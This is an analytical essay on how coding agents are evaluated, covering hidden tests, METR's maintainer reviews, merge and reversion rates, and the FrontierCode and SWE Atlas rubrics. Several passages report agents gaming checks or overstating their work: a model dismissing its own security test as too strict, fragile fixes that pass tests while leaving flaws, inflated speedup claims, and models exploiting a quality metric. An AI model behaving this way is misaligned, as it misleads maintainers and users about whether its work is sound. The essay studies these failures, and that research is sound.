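A test can't catch a mistake that its author also made. This happens in benchmarks when the tests come from a single solution. For Ma and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the reference solutions, and running them produced the expected results. The reference solutions therefore always pass, and any error in them counts as correct. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that this method assumes that the reference meets the requirement and that the tests don't depend on the reference's incidental behaviour.

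Merged code doesn't always meet the requirement. In every SusVibes task, the programmers' original version passed the functional tests but contained a vulnerability. Cognition's reference solutions differ from the merged pull request in 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, and the company's audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged code. In one project, an agent found a security hole that the maintainers had missed.

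If the volunteer who wrote the original comment export forgot about legal holds, the volunteer's tests probably don't include a comment under legal hold, and an agent that also forgets will pass. A worse case is when the tests do include one and record the volunteer's output as correct, because an agent that withholds the comment will then fail.

Agents create the same problem when they test their own work. Suppose the operator asks for an export of "the comments", meaning every comment on the site, but the agent interprets this as only those on the current article. It writes a test with one article and two comments, and the test passes. More tests won't help if the agent keeps the same interpretation. FrontierCode requires the agent's tests to fail on the old code, which excludes tests that check nothing, but this test would meet the requirement because the old code has no export and the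 test would fail on it.

Wu and colleagues examined a run in which Kimi-K3 overlooked a security risk. The agent had to rebuild a Java service that imports data in YAML, a text format for structured data. It used the default YAML loader, which lets anyone who uploads a file make the server create objects of their choice. The agent wrote 27 checks of its own, found and fixed a problem with damaged archives, and expanded the checks to 33. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe loader and passed both sets of tests.

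An agent's own tests can help once the agent has noticed a security requirement. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions on SusVibes were more often secure when the agent had planned and tested for the relevant requirement. Noticing the risk may have led to both the tests and the safer code, so the comparison doesn't show how much testing alone helps. In other runs, Kimi-K3's own tests revealed a security problem, but the model dismissed the test as too strict.

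### Does training on test results favour such code?

Wu and colleagues suggest that agents may neglect unstated policies because developers train them to pass tests, but their study didn't train any models to check this. The explanation is plausible, because a standard way to train coding agents is to reward only patches that pass every test, according to *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Both comment exports would get the same reward, so training wouldn't directly favour the one that calls `can_read`. It could even favour the one that copies the rule, if writing a rule afresh passes more reliably than finding and using the shared function.

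There is better evidence that training on correctness alone ignores design than that it makes design worse. *RLPF* (2026) reports that a model trained this way can learn to pass the tests while many of its passing programs remain slow. Adding speed to the reward changed which correct programs the model wrote. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), training on correctness raised the share of tasks solved in one try from 35.2% to 39.6%, but a separate verification score rose only from 26.8% to 28.5%. That score reached 41.7% when verification was fully included in the reward. In these experiments, the quality left out of the reward improved little, but neither result shows that it declined.

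Bad design also has other causes. Kadam cites a 2021 test in which about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for risky scenarios were vulnerable, years before test-based rewards became standard for coding agents. People introduced the vulnerabilities in SusVibes. Kadam also found that more capable models write more maintainable and more secure code, the opposite of what one would expect from newer models if training on tests steadily damaged design. Newer models differ in many other ways, though, so training on tests could still be making their designs worse than they would otherwise be. A clearer answer would require training the same model with and without test rewards and comparing the design of the solutions that pass.

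Rewarding good design directly is also difficult. Kadam's review of 628 studies found that optimizing for a single automated measure of quality encourages models to exploit it. Some models produced fixes that met the measuring tool's criteria but did not satisfy human reviewers, and others learned to write trivial code.

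## Do maintainers accept what the tests accept?

Design faults that tests can't detect may still be obvious to maintainers. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 pull requests that agents had written for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest.

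The code came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project in its historical state. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they would any contribution, and either accepted it or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR didn't tell them which changes came from agents, though they may sometimes have guessed. For the main results, the maintainers reviewed only solutions that had passed the hidden tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected.

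### The 68% baseline

Maintainers can disagree about the same code, so a rejection doesn't prove that a change is bad. To measure this, METR included 47 of the human reference solutions, all previously merged by the projects, among the changes the maintainers reviewed. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated a reference solution as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections probably concerned final details.

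METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68% baseline. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score would be 50%, meaning that they accepted its work half as often as work the projects had merged. The test scores need no adjustment because every reference solution passes the tests.

After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

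The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, which is considerable with only 47 solutions. A 95% confidence interval for the 68% baseline runs from about 54% to 80%. Across that range, the adjusted gap would keep the same direction but vary from about 15 to 29 points.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because they submitted a first attempt, while the reference solutions are final versions that people could revise after feedback. The study by Watanabe and colleagues showed that people's first attempts often need changes too. METR therefore warns against treating its result as a comparison of agents with people.

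### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers could object that a change didn't solve the problem, that it broke other code, or that its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are faults in behaviour that the tests missed, while the third concerns design and style.

The reasons solutions failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing solutions. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often, and many more of its solutions failed on code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

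METR also converted both standards into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on test results but only about 8 minutes based on maintainers' decisions. The exact figures are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but they suggest that a horizon based on tests can greatly overstate how much mergeable work an agent can do.

### How far the result extends

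The study favoured the agents in some ways, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests and removed leftover debugging files before the review. It may also have disadvantaged them, because the maintainers had no automated project checks to rely on and the agents couldn't respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, so it doesn't present the gap as a fixed limit on the models' abilities.

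A more serious concern is that METR counted every test failure as a rejection without showing those solutions to the maintainers. This assumes that the tests reject no good work. METR checked 31 failed solutions to 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue. But those 31 were not a random sample, and the later audits by OpenAI and by Aggarwal and Hu found overly strict tests in a sizeable share of Verified's tasks. If the maintainers would have accepted some of the failed solutions, the true gap is smaller.

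The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. There is only weak evidence that the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

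The main reason for caution is that the tasks were small. The reference solutions in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with 790 in FeatureBench. A larger change gives a maintainer more to object to, so the gap could be wider for complex features, but this study doesn't show whether it is.

### An earlier look at larger tasks

METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 used 18 tasks closer to the size of a feature, with reference changes averaging more than 500 lines. Fifteen came from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours.

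Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' hidden tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions and found that none could be merged without changes. The table shows the faults they found.

| Fault | In the 11 solutions that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
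| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The solutions that passed the tests were much more likely than those that failed to have working main functionality, but they had almost as many other faults. The reviewers estimated that a passing solution still needed 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole task. The average across all 15 solutions was 42 minutes. An agent that saves two-thirds of the writing time can be well worth using, although these estimates are rough and leave out the time needed to find the faults.

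This result is worse than the one from March 2026 partly because the standard was stricter. In August, a solution failed if it lacked adequate tests, whereas the March reviewers were told to ignore that fault. But every solution in August had at least three of the five kinds of fault, so each would still have had at least two even if inadequate tests hadn't counted.

None of the four solutions that passed were mergeable, but with so small a sample, the true share could still be as high as 49%. The reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, and the agent used one model from early 2025 in a simple harness. Both projects are large and have demanding standards, so a small company might accept code for an internal tool that stdlib-js's maintainers would reject.

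Nobody appears to have repeated either study with models from 2026. In the online discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?*, one commenter objects that the March study stops just before a noticeable jump in quality around Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. That is an impression, but it fits the large gains those models made on other benchmarks. For newer models, the nearest substitute for these studies is the FrontierCode benchmark.

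### How often real projects merge agents' work

Outside such experiments, maintainers now decide on many pull requests from agents. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a GitHub report that agents were opening more than 17 million a month in June 2026. Much of the research uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) gives its size as about 930,000 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Researchers often use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from repositories that more than 100 users have starred (roughly, bookmarked). The subset ends in July 2025, so the agents it covers are now well out of date.

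In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) selected 7,156 closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. Maintainers merged 69.3% of them, but the rate depended heavily on the type of work.

| Type of change | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Routine upkeep, such as version updates | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| Restructuring | 71.2% |
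| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance | 55.4% |

The 16-point gap between documentation and features may mean that agents write better documentation than features, or that reviewers are less strict about documentation. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found higher rates for documentation and maintenance than for functional work.

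Maintainers merged many of these pull requests only after revisions. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, 54.9% of merged Claude Code pull requests needed no revision. If the same were true of merged features, maintainers would merge about 36% of feature pull requests unchanged (0.661 × 0.549). This is a rough guess from two different datasets, and it may well be too high because the typical Claude Code pull request in that study added just 48 lines.

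In the typical revised pull request, the later commits changed almost as many lines as the original submission. In 15.4% of the revised pull requests, the later commits added functionality. In one case, Claude Code had built a basic tool for posting review comments, and a later commit added support for comments that span several lines. Claude was listed as a co-author of at least one later commit in 41.1% of the revised pull requests, so "revised" doesn't always mean that a person rewrote the code.

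### Why merge rates mislead

Even within one dataset, the merge rate depends on which pull requests researchers count. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) started from the same 33,596 pull requests as Pinna and colleagues but didn't require them to have a comment or review. The first column of results below is calculated from Kraishan's counts.

| Agent | Merged, out of all pull requests | Merged, out of closed ones with outside comments or reviews |
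|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% |

Copilot ranks last by the first method but is fairly close to the other agents by the second. Neither column measures how often an agent's first attempt is right, because a merge rate depends on several human decisions.

Some of these decisions make agents look better than they are. Developers choose which tasks to delegate, and Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* that developers mostly give agents repetitive, well-structured work. Developers can also discard poor results, which then don't appear in the data. Unrecorded corrections and careless reviews raise the acceptance rate further.

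Pull requests are also rejected for reasons other than technical faults, which makes agents look worse. Of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues inspected, 12.0% were passed over for another solution, and 5.4% were opened only to trigger automated checks. Technical faults were the visible reason in 4.4%. For 64.1%, nobody gave a reason, so the real share of technical faults could be much higher.

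A project's rules can also keep good code from being accepted. Treude and Baltes describe how Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. Ladybird, a web browser, accepts code only from its own maintainers. OpenAI's Codex repository takes no outside code at all, partly because its team can easily produce the code with Codex.

Together, these effects can produce a plausible merge rate that is a poor measure of the agent's performance. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and 50 are right. The developers notice 30 of the 50 failures, discard them and open 70 pull requests. The maintainers then reject 10 good changes for reasons unrelated to correctness and merge 10 bad ones. In total they merge 50 of the 70, or 71%, although only half of the attempts were right and one in five merged changes is wrong.

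Some evidence suggests that whether a pull request is merged depends more on the project's habits than on the code. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Maintainers had merged 57% of those that were no longer open. The merge rate rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the project, and from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent pull requests that the project had previously merged. The type of fix, the description and the tests made no detectable difference, although merged fixes tended to delete a larger share of the lines they changed. Maintainers may be justified in trusting agents based on past results, but the same pattern would appear if some projects merged nearly everything.

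### How closely people review the changes

It is hard to establish how often maintainers approve agents' work without reading it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the merged agent pull requests in its sample had received no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, this share had fallen to nearly the human level of about 14%. The developer who had started the agent was the only reviewer for 40.1% of agent pull requests; the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' work is independently reviewed more or less often than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

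Data from companies suggest that review is becoming slower and less complete. Treude and Baltes cite figures from Faros AI, which compared each organization's periods of lowest and highest AI use, covering 22,000 developers. When AI use was highest, the median time in review was 441.5% longer, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review. Faros AI has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for measuring developers' work, and other things may have changed between the periods. Some reviews may also now take place in conversations with the agent, which a count based on pull requests would miss.

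Larger changes seem to wait longer for review. In Kraishan's data, the typical Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and waited 12.6 hours for its first human review. The other agents' pull requests typically changed fewer than 100 lines and waited between one and four hours. The comparison covers only pull requests with recorded reviews, and other differences between the agents' users may also have contributed to the longer wait.

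### What happens after the merge

Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged performance fixes by coding agents to see whether they worked. Eighteen delivered the claimed speedup, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. In one pull request to the scheduling program Cal.com, Devin claimed to have cut a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Two maintainers looked at the change and merged it within about an hour, and neither reported repeating the measurement. Ordinary tests seldom check speed, so the failure rate for new features could be quite different.

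The easiest sign of failure to count is a reversion, in which developers undo a merged change. Kraishan found reversions within 90 days for 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ clearly from the rate for people. All these rates are approximate because Kraishan searched for later commits that changed the same main file and mentioned a reversion in their message. This search can count the reversion of a different change to that file, and it misses faulty code that somebody rewrote without mentioning a reversion.

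Studies of later bug fixes have had conflicting results. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests in Python projects with as many human ones and found that the agents' were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less so. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' work had higher odds of later receiving a verified fix. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, also found more bug fixes to agents' code when they tracked individual lines in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones. After accounting for differences between projects and types of file, the rate of bug fixes was 49% higher for agents' code, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5% to 112% higher. The overall rate of change, for any reason, did not differ significantly.

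Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analyzed 854,139 lines in 88 ways to see how often the conclusion changed. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in most of the comparisons that showed a difference. Devin's code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when the researchers treated every line as independent evidence. But one commit can change hundreds of lines at once, and when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, the number fell to three.

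Rahman and colleagues also found that Xia and Miller's result on corrective changes depends on the method used to classify commits as bug fixes. Labels from simple keyword rules matched people's labels poorly, while labels from language models matched them about as well as two people's labels match each other. Xia and Miller mostly used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and their labels closely matched a person's on 100 commits. The higher rate of bug fixes is plausible but not settled.

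Long-lasting code isn't necessarily good either. In a survival study, the comment export with the copied permission rule would count as a success for as long as nobody changed it.

Closer review might prevent some of this later work. Xia and Miller found that later commits change agents' lines more often, relative to human lines, in projects that merge more pull requests without review. This relative rate rises by about 6% for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review. The association is barely statistically significant, and teams that skip reviews may also be careless in other ways. Together, the six project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

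## Can a benchmark grade design as well as behaviour?

Maintainers can recognise a badly designed feature, but their reviews are slow, and two maintainers may judge the same code differently. In June 2026, the AI company Cognition released FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to turn maintainers' judgment into a grade that a computer can reproduce. Lu and colleagues at Cognition recruited more than 20 open-source developers, who wrote 150 tasks based on 36 projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's general rules for testing, formatting and style, but has to infer everything else from the code, as a new human contributor would.

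### How FrontierCode grades a change

The maintainer who writes a task also writes its rubric, a list of criteria that the grader scores separately. There are six ways to check a criterion:

1. **Injected tests.** The grader adds hidden tests to the finished project and runs them. All of them must pass.
2. **Commands.** The grader runs the project's build, formatting checks or existing tests, which must finish without an error.
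3. **The agent's own tests on the old code.** These must fail, because a test that passes before the feature exists can't be checking the feature.
4. **Adapted tests.** Where a task has many valid solutions, a language model edits the hidden tests or the application so that they fit the names and wording the agent chose. The tests then run as usual.
5. **Scope limits.** The maintainer can list the files that the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete, and can cap the number of changed lines or files. A model can also check that the edits stay within a particular function.
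6. **Written criteria.** A language model reads the change and scores it against a sentence such as "the export uses the existing permission function".

Adapted tests should prevent false negatives like the `get_annotation` case in SWE-bench Verified, but the model adapting them may change too much and remove an important check. When Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen tests that were probably sound, some wrong solutions passed.

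Each criterion is either blocking or non-blocking. A maintainer would insist on the blocking criteria before merging, and these can concern design, speed or scope as well as correct output. Non-blocking criteria cover qualities such as readability and style. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets.

Suppose an agent's comment export gets these results on an invented rubric:

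| Criterion | How the grader checks it | Blocking | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file contains the right comments for each type of user | Injected tests | Yes | 30 | Yes |
| The project builds and its existing tests pass | Command | Yes | 15 | Yes |
| The agent's tests fail on the old code | Agent's tests on the old code | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| Only the export and the moderation page change | Scope limit | Yes | 10 | Yes |
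| The export calls `can_read` | Written criterion | Yes | 15 | Yes |
| The help page mentions the export | Written criterion | No | 10 | Yes |
| Names follow the project's style | Written criterion | No | 10 | No |

This export passes with a score of 90 out of 100. If the agent had copied the permission rule instead of calling `can_read`, it would have met criteria worth 75 points but scored zero.

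If the five runs of this task scored 100, 90, 90, 0 and 0, the average score would be 56% and the pass rate 60%. The average score is the pass rate multiplied by the average score of the passing solutions, so it can't be higher than the pass rate. A published score of 45.5% means at least 45.5% of the solutions passed. If those solutions scored 85% on average, the pass rate would be about 54%.

The zero rule suits someone who wants to merge the code without editing it. It is less informative for a developer willing to make small repairs, because an export with one copied rule, like the `LOG_WARNING` solution, gets the same score as one that doesn't run.

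### How the authors test their criteria

A rubric is harder to check than a set of tests. An author checks tests by looking for wrong solutions that pass and right ones that fail. A rubric can give two working solutions different scores, so its author also has to confirm that the better one scores higher.

Lu and colleagues describe three exercises for testing a task's grading. First, the task's author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. For the comment export, this might be code that always returns the two comments used in the test. Devin, Cognition's own coding agent, also looks for ways to cheat. Second, the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, such as an export that a background job prepares and sends by email. If this solution fails, the rubric is too rigid. Third, the author writes four solutions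 of different quality, meant to score between 0 and 100%. If a clumsy version outscores a tidy one, the weights need to change.

The experienced lead of the author's team reviews the result first, then a Cognition researcher does, and most tasks go back for revision several times. The researchers also solve a random sample of tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. These checks should catch many of the faults that earlier audits found in SWE-Bench Pro, but they would probably miss a mistaken assumption that everyone involved shares.

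### Scores from June to November 2026

FrontierCode 1.0 reported results for its 50 hardest tasks (Diamond), its 100 hardest (Main) and all 150 (Extended). The table shows the leading model in each published comparison.

| Date | Version and tasks | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1.0 Diamond | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| June | 1.0 Main | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| June | 1.0 Extended | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
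| July | 1.1 Main | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% |
| September | 1.1 Main | GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% |
| October | 1.1 Main | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| October | 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| November | 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

The July and September figures come from Cognition's launch announcements for its own models, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) and *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

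The 13.4% score attracted the most attention at the launch, but it depends heavily on which tasks Cognition put in the hardest set. Because the three sets overlap, we can also work out scores for the easier tasks. If all three June scores came from the same effort setting, Opus 4.8 scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. The benchmark therefore already included many tasks that the best agent could usually do to a maintainer's standard.

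With only fifty tasks, the estimate is also imprecise. If we treat them as a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 13.4% could be as wide as about 7% to 25%. The newsletter Latent Space noted questions about variance and reproducibility at the launch, and Cognition responded to them.

### Why the versions don't form one trend

Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the Main set in June and 46.5% on the Main set of version 1.1 a month later. The model was the same, so most of the 12-point gain must come from changes in the benchmark or in how Cognition ran it. The rules on internet access are one possible source. According to Epoch AI, version 1.1 distinguishes legitimate internet use from looking up a solution, which scores zero.

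Cognition changed more in version 2.0, taking tasks from 55% more repositories and adding more security and performance work. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and there are 43% more blocking criteria. Each additional blocking criterion is another chance to score zero, so scores can fall even when the code is equally good.

If every model had lost the same number of points, we could simply add them back. But the losses varied greatly:

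| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

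These eight models scored within 11 points of one another on version 1.1 but are spread over 28 points on version 2.0. This better separation was one of Cognition's aims. It also reveals large differences that version 1.1 didn't show in how well the models handle bigger changes with more requirements.

Progress is easier to see within one version. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, scored 38.5%, Opus 4.8 scored 46.5%, and Opus 5.5, which Cognition tested by October, scored 54.6%. On version 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 3.6 points, which is small given that each score comes from the model's best-scoring effort setting.

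### What "thoroughness" adds

Some criteria in version 2.0 check for what Cognition calls thoroughness. They cover conditions for correct behaviour that the request doesn't state but that an agent can be expected to infer from the request and the existing code. In the comment export, withholding comments under legal hold would be one such condition. These criteria are meant to catch solutions that appear to do what the user asked but leave or introduce a serious fault.

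These criteria mainly concern behaviour, so ordinary tests could in principle check many of them. But benchmarks that rely on hidden tests usually avoid unstated requirements, because testing for them can look unfair. Cognition contrasts its prompts with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which asks for a faster version of a graph-comparison routine. That prompt specifies which functions to leave out, which kinds of graph the grader will use and how large the speedup must be. An agent can do well on such a task without working out what the user left unsaid.

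There is independent evidence that this kind of fault is common. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and caused no erroneous change in the application's behaviour, and few repairs met that standard. The models often secured only some of the vulnerable code paths, or added a fragile check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers chose difficult cases, so the success rate on routine repairs is probably higher.

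Thoroughness can conflict with scope limits. Suppose the operator reports that comments starting with "=" run as formulas in the exported file, and the same fault exists in a separate export of user accounts. A thorough agent fixes both. But if the maintainer's rubric allows changes only to the comment export, and that limit is blocking, the agent scores zero. Cognition says maintainers calibrate each rubric carefully to address such problems, and a good maintainer would notice this one. Still, an agent often has to guess how far the maintainer wants it to go, and people would also differ in their guesses.

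### SWE Atlas: separate results for tests and design

A FrontierCode score combines faults of behaviour and faults of design. SWE Atlas, a benchmark from the AI data company Scale AI, makes them easier to see separately. *SWE Atlas*, by Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, describes 284 tasks of three kinds. In 124, the agent answers a question about a codebase, usually by running the software. In 90 it writes tests, and in 70 it refactors code, which means improving the structure without changing what the program does. The agent never has to build a new feature, but the refactoring tasks test skills needed for that, such as moving shared logic to one place and updating everything that uses it. The reference solutions for the refactoring tasks are more than twice as large as those in SWE-Bench Pro.

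For refactoring, the grader first runs existing and new tests to check that behaviour is unchanged. A language model then answers yes or no to each criterion in a rubric, which has 17 criteria on average. Some concern the main goal, such as removing duplication. Others require the agent to delete old definitions and unused imports, or penalize harmful changes. To succeed, the agent has to pass the tests and meet every criterion except those about documentation, which are reported separately.

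These are the success rates for some of the models from early 2026, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the share of the 284 tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

| Model and harness | Questions | Writing tests | Refactoring | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 40.8% | 44.4% | 44.3% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 40.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 16.0% | 31.2% | 33.8% | 13.9% |
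| GLM 5, mini-SWE-agent | 20.5% | 28.7% | 24.2% | 11.6% |

Every model passed the tests on 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks, but the share that met the rubric was about 15 to 40 points lower. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided harmful patterns 94% of the time, but its pass rate was 75% on cleaning up old code and 70% on the main structural goals. Its typical fault was therefore unfinished work. The agents did best at moving code to a more suitable place, which mostly involves moving files and updating references. Splitting up tangled code was harder.

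In one task, the agent had to replace a two-step procedure in k6, a tool for testing how websites handle heavy traffic, with a single function and delete the old procedure. Claude Opus 4.7 did so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new function but left the old functions in place. Its version also ran the code again on every call instead of reusing the earlier result. A hidden test detected this in all three runs. A test of the program's output could have detected the repeated work but not the leftover functions.

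SWE Atlas's test-writing tasks use a stricter check than FrontierCode, which runs the agent's tests on the old code and so excludes few tests of a new feature. SWE Atlas keeps the function but replaces its contents with a stub that does nothing useful. The agent's tests must pass on the working version and fail on the stub. In one case, the stub always returned zero and GPT-5.4 had tested a situation where zero was the right answer, so its test passed on both versions. FrontierCode could add a similar check by running the agent's tests on an export that returns an empty file.

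### How often model graders agree with people

Both benchmarks depend on language models to judge code, and those models make mistakes. Raghavendra and colleagues had people and three models grade a total of 200 criteria on work by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

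A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.88, GPT-5 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.78. If people and models each judge half of the criteria to be met, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.88 means they give the same answer 94% of the time. The researchers chose Opus 4.5 to grade all their results.

That is much better than the roughly 81% agreement that Yu, Wang and colleagues found when models judged whether patches followed a project's design rules. The narrower question probably helps, because the SWE Atlas grader decides only whether the code meets one specific statement and is instructed not to form its own opinion of the code's quality. High agreement therefore shows that the model applies the rubric much as people do, but not that the rubric describes good design. To address that, three experts reviewed the tasks, and the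 team removed any criterion that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

The grader was also consistent. Opus 4.5 graded 510 criteria five times each and gave the same answer every time on 99.2% of them, although all the criteria came from question-answering tasks. Different models agreed with one another less closely, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.84. Changing the grader could therefore change the scores, and the researchers advise developers to compare models only under the same version of the grader.

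Even a small grading error rate matters when a solution has to meet every criterion. If a refactoring task has ten required criteria and the grader judges each one correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, a flawless solution passes only 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 38.6% of the refactoring tasks in the simple mini-SWE-agent harness. If the grader made errors at that rate but never passed a wrong solution, the model's true success rate would be about 72%. That is close to the share of solutions that pass the tests, so grading errors could in theory explain most of the gap between the test and rubric results.

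This calculation is too pessimistic, because errors probably cluster on a few unclear criteria and some disagreements must be human mistakes. Random errors also can't explain why Opus 4.7 scored 70% on the structural criteria and MiniMax M2.5 only 41%. The gap between test and rubric results is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

The launch post for FrontierCode gives no comparable figure for agreement between its model graders and maintainers. Some of its written criteria concern readability or whether code follows the conventions of its language, which are harder to judge than whether an old function has been removed. Lu and colleagues say they use ordinary tests wherever a computer can check a criterion and reserve model graders for more subjective qualities. A grading error on a non-blocking criterion loses a solution only a few points, but an error on a blocking criterion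 can lose it the whole score or let an unacceptable solution pass.

### Whose standard is it?

FrontierCode measures how well an agent meets the standard of the maintainer who wrote the task. METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of solutions that their own projects had already merged, so another maintainer of the same project might well choose different blocking criteria. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary on the launch, argues that the review process makes subjective judgment more consistent and easier to trace but doesn't make it objective. That seems right, and Lu and colleagues also call rubric design inherently subjective. They argue, though, that the person who decides what gets merged is the right person to define "mergeable" for that project.

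Cognition's researchers solved some of the tasks themselves, but the launch post doesn't include their scores. Without a human baseline, it is hard to know whether 49.1% is far below what a skilled outside contributor would achieve on a first attempt.

### A benchmark from a company that sells an agent

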